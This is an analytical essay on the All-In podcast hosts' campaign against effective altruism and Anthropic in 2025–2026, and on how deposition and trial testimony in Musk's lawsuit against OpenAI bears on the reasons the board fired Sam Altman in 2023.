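By the end of May 2025, All-In was attacking EA by name. Sacks, who had become Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency that year, led the discussion in the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. The word "returns" suggests the hosts had attacked EA before, perhaps when Bankman-Fried's company collapsed.

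Sacks described a network centred on the EA movement, the Biden administration's AI staff and Anthropic. He said Open Philanthropy had funded many of the groups that warned about AI, with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who had handed out that money, was married to Amodei's sister, an Anthropic co-founder, and two of Biden's senior AI officials now worked at Anthropic. Sacks thought all of them wanted "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control over the computing power that AI needs. He said Republicans did not realise where the ideology came from, and that the people behind it needed to be "Loomered", after Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns to get officials dismissed for disloyalty to Trump.

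Sacks did not mention Altman's firing in the segment. This is striking because Karnofsky and Toner both linked Open Philanthropy to OpenAI's board, so the firing would have been an obvious example for anyone who believed that EA had nearly destroyed OpenAI. Sacks instead named Bankman-Fried as the movement's best-known member.

The argument nevertheless resembles what Sacks had said about the OpenAI board in December 2023, that people without a profit motive pursue "political agendas". In 2025 he applied it to a whole network of charities. The funding and employment ties he listed can't show whether the warnings are wrong. Sacks accepted that AI might grow beyond human control. He thought this much less likely than China winning the AI race, which he put at perhaps 30 percent, and he argued that Biden's rules would not have prevented a loss of control anyway.

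His co-hosts were less sure that the fear was sincere. Palihapitiya said that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and called this a smart business strategy. Sacks answered that he thought Anthropic's people believed the warnings "all the time". Calacanis said that some people with "god complexes" believed them, while others with money at stake used them. Friedberg said that fear is a great way to get into power.

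In July 2025 the hosts were on stage at the event for Trump's AI Action Plan, which Sacks had helped to produce. Fortune (2025) reported that Friedberg told the audience AI was "not destroying jobs". In October Sacks accused Anthropic on X of using fear to capture regulators. Fortune reported that Reid Hoffman, the former OpenAI director, defended the company. Amodei replied with a statement that quoted Vice President Vance in support of his own position. Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, and pointed out that the California law it had backed exempted smaller companies. On 3 November Andreessen's firm, a16z, released *David Sacks* (2025), an interview about the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

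### Anthropic and the hosts in 2026

All-In spent much of two consecutive weekly episodes on Anthropic in June 2026. On 13 June, according to Shortform's episode summaries, *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, the hosts discussed complaints about the company's new model, Fable. The complaints were about how long Anthropic kept users' data and how opaque its content filtering was. The hosts also warned that the government oversight Amodei wanted could eliminate competition.

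The government had meanwhile told Anthropic to limit Fable 5 to US citizens because of a security weakness. Anthropic could not separate users by citizenship, so it had shut the model down. The notes for 19 June from All-In Podcast (2026) list almost half an hour on the ban, then a segment in which "Claude psychoanalyzes its creator, Dario Amodei". Summify's machine-made summary, *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal*, reports Sacks as saying that Anthropic had widened access to an earlier model without consulting the White House, and that Amodei had then reacted defensively. Sacks blamed Amodei's "epistemic exceptionalism", a conviction that his own reasoning is uniquely correct. Anthropic responded that the security weakness was minor.

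Neither June episode's summary mentions Altman's firing. OpenAI's governance came up on 1 May, but in connection with Musk's lawsuit over its nonprofit mission. On 21 August, Sacks argued that proposed rules would help the established companies and might hand the lead to China, in an episode whose title included the phrase "AI Doomer Trap" (Shortform, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up*, 2026).

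In September the attack on EA became something close to government policy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under-secretaries called the ideology "dangerous", Forlini reported. She saw the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. The All-In hosts spent much of an episode on a former Anthropic researcher's warnings and, according to Basu, portrayed the alarm that followed as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. A few days after the episode, Trump called in to All-In's conference and dismissed the fear of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax".

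Sacks no longer works in the White House, but he co-chairs the president's science council, which he and Friedberg both joined in March 2026. Andreessen is also a member. Basu describes Sacks as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump, and reports that he helped weaken a government plan to review new AI models for 90 days before release. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

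Effective altruists have begun to answer their critics in public, according to the AFP report *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). AFP describes Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now denies any link to it.

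## What testimony and documents have shown about why Altman was fired

The directors who removed Altman did not explain their decision in detail until May 2024. Toner then told the podcast The TED AI Show that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board", Fortune (2024) reported. At about the same time, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately told the board they had grave concerns about a culture of lying.

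Toner gave several examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board, and the directors found out on Twitter. Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in AI startups, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. After Toner published the paper that praised Anthropic, she said, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

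The candour explanation is that the directors removed Altman because they could no longer trust what he told them. No single episode on the list looks like grounds for dismissal, and Toner has never said that any of them was. But the directors were part-time outsiders supervising a company on behalf of a charity, and they depended on Altman for much of what they knew about it. McCauley later testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

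### OpenAI's reply and the WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, members of the new board, replied in The Economist that they did not accept the two women's claims. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended in March 2024. He also conceded that he could have handled his dispute with one director "with more grace and care", according to Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN* (2024).

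OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The summary supports the former directors more than the new board's reply suggests. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing and that the board's 17 November announcement had accurately stated its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" but that the directors had been within their rights to remove him. Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

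Taylor and Summers emphasized another finding, that the board's decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This does not contradict Toner, who complained about what Altman had told the board.

The review was hardly independent, because Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Zilis, who had left the board in early 2023, later testified that she was most worried that the firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

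### Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Most of the later evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable mission he had helped fund. The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland in April and May 2026. The advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

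The verdict therefore left open whether Altman had lied to his board, but Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Murati, Zilis and Altman all testified under oath. Altman said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

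Several of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Altman's job was at stake because Musk wanted the court to remove him. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Toner and McCauley had no shares in OpenAI, but they had a controversial decision to defend.

### Who started it

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns about Altman. Sutskever said under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said he had not thought it feasible until a series of departures from the board left a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This supports Ryan Carey's suggestion on the EA Forum that the vacancies mattered a great deal.

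After Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

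Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026).

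This sequence is hard to reconcile with the effective-altruism explanation. The accusations came from OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, and D'Angelo probably asked for the documents. Toner and McCauley agreed with the decision, and Toner said the executives' concerns had strengthened the board's own, but neither of them started the process that led to it.

The hosts' account also fits poorly with the testimony and documents, because D'Angelo and Sutskever, the two directors they had vouched for, did much of the work that led to the firing. D'Angelo was still on the board when it endorsed Altman in March 2024.

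Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked important parts of the memo, which makes it weaker evidence than its length suggests. He had written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He had also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and said it "didn't occur" to him to ask Brockman. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo suggested other people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

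Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of Altman is more believable because it went against his financial interest. His criticism of the board did not go against that interest, although it also reflected badly on him.

Murati supplied some of the missing firsthand evidence when she testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. In September 2022 she had also given Altman a written list of complaints about panic, changing priorities and people who went behind her back.

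Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors had treated Murati's complaints about Altman as support for firing him, and do not seem to have found out whether she wanted him fired.

### Was it about safety?

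Murati called her concerns "completely management related". WilmerHale also found that safety was not the reason for the firing. Toner and McCauley said Altman was fired for being dishonest and resisting oversight.

However, they said he was dishonest about safety procedures, among other things. The model in Murati's example was GPT-4 Turbo. Another of the board's complaints concerned Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India before the deployment safety board had assessed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts that release among the red flags that led to the firing. A director can object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking the model is dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra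 reported. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answers assumed that its version of the facts was true.

Some evidence also supports the milder claim that the directors' beliefs about AI made them less tolerant of evasion. McCauley testified that they were increasingly unsure of their ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to Field, Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". That is Murati's summary, written while she was helping to bring him back. If it is accurate, the directors' distrust of Altman was hard to separate from their fear of what OpenAI might build by that weekend.

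The testimony about Anthropic is the best new evidence for the effective-altruism explanation. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever describes a proposal, made on the weekend after the firing, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, with Toner the most supportive.

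By his account, the directors were willing to hand OpenAI to a rival that Toner had praised for its caution. But the talks came after the firing, when the directors badly needed a chief executive and their staff were threatening to leave. The talks are therefore better evidence of whom the directors trusted with OpenAI than of why they dismissed Altman.

Sutskever also confirmed that Toner made the most damaging remark in the employees' letter. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he "definitely" did not think she was right that weekend.

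His deposition also complicates Toner's account of how she was treated. He testified that he thought her paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at least at one point. Altman may still have lied to other directors about her, but he was not the only one who wanted her to leave.

### What happened to Q*

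Sacks's theory that a research breakthrough panicked the board has held up worst. On the day Reuters reported the letter about Q*, The Verge cited a source who said the board never received such a letter and research progress played no part in the firing. Sutskever's testimony also makes panic unlikely, because he said he had wanted Altman out for at least a year and had been waiting for enough board votes to remove him.

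Q* was a real project, and Sacks was right that it mattered. OpenAI later called it Strawberry, and it led to o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem step by step before answering. But Q* did not necessarily cause Altman's firing just because the discovery came in the same month.

Calacanis, who suspected conflicts of interest on the first night, was closer. The Startup Fund was the sort of arrangement he had in mind, although OpenAI has said Altman had no financial stake in it. Robertson and colleagues reported that Zilis testified she had also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

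### Why the staff signed

The texts between Altman and Murati support Sacks's description of a "counter coup operation" better than anything he had in 2023. The two exchanged 78 messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so he knew about it before the directors received it. Murati was its first signatory. Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

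The leaders coordinated the letter, but the staff may still have signed it willingly. The witnesses who explained why they signed gave similar reasons. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

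None of this disproves Palihapitiya's argument about the $86 billion share sale. Few people would testify that they had signed for the money, and two or three witnesses cannot show why more than 700 people signed. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own shares that Saturday. For safety staff like Campbell, at least, the Microsoft offer may have been a reason to bring Altman back rather than an attractive alternative.

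The directors misjudged how the firing would affect OpenAI. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that the board had not expected the firing to destabilise the company.

### Why the directors said so little

The directors kept quiet before the firing because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out. This explains why they gave Microsoft almost no warning, but not why they gave the staff no examples afterwards.

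One reason was that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, according to Keach Hagey, the Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025). Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Field reported that, in Toner's view, Murati held back until it was clear who would win and did not realize that her own support could decide the outcome.

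Field reported that the directors issued a statement on the Sunday saying Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign the statement, which again gave no example.

This partly answers Sacks's charge that the board was incompetent whether or not it had good cause. The directors had reasons and 52 pages of material, but some of it was unchecked hearsay, and publishing it could have led to a lawsuit. Sacks's criticism of how they handled the firing still stands, because they could have mentioned the launch of ChatGPT and the Startup Fund without exposing Murati or relying on the memo. Toner used both examples six months later.

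Sutskever agreed with the hosts here. He testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Murati said the directors had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

### How the hosts' forecasts turned out

The hosts expected the tender offer to go through at $86 billion. It did go through, although some press reports gave the valuation only as $80 billion or more. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. Employees who sold therefore gave up most of the later gains.

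They were also right to expect "leak after leak", though the most revealing material came out through Musk's lawsuit, which made public the memo's main accusations, Altman's texts with Murati and long extracts from the depositions.

Palihapitiya predicted lawsuits over the board's power to declare AGI, and he was partly right. In his first complaint, filed in February 2024, Musk asked a court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. But Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, not the directors Palihapitiya had wanted to insure, and by 2026 the trial was mainly about the charity's mission. The directors' legal risk has also shrunk, because OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI.

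The prediction that Altman would have "total control" is harder to judge. The directors who had challenged him left, he regained his board seat within four months, and Sutskever and Murati both later left the company. But the October 2025 restructuring gave him no controlling block of shares, and the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the corporation's directors, who can legally dismiss him. Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but Bloomberg reported that he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect one through Y Combinator. His practical power in 2023 came from the staff and investors, and the restructuring did not reduce it.

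Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal is a separate dispute. Schizer testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and Schizer replied that it could have had more.

### What the hosts asked Altman

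Altman came on All-In on 10 May 2024, eighteen days before Toner's interview appeared. Calacanis asked him what had happened, and whether someone had stabbed him in the back or OpenAI had found AGI. Altman described the weekend and his return but did not say why the board had fired him. He said he strongly disagreed with what the directors had done but had never doubted their integrity or commitment to the mission. These comments were more generous to the directors than most of what the hosts had said in December.

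Altman told the hosts that he had originally taken no equity in OpenAI because of its limit on directors with a financial interest. He said that OpenAI, not he, would own the equity in any chip or device company that came out of his projects. These answers were relevant to the conflicts of interest that Calacanis had suspected in 2023, but the hosts could not yet ask him about Toner's statement on the Startup Fund.

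Since then the show has followed OpenAI's governance mostly through Musk's lawsuit. All-In opened episode 169 with the news that Musk had sued. The hosts later interviewed Musk in *Elon Musk*, an episode marking three years since he bought Twitter, and discussed the case, the for-profit conversion and how much of OpenAI he should own. They discussed the case again on 1 May 2026, during the first week of the trial. The jury heard testimony from Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever only after that episode, and none of the hosts is known to have revised his 2023 account in response.
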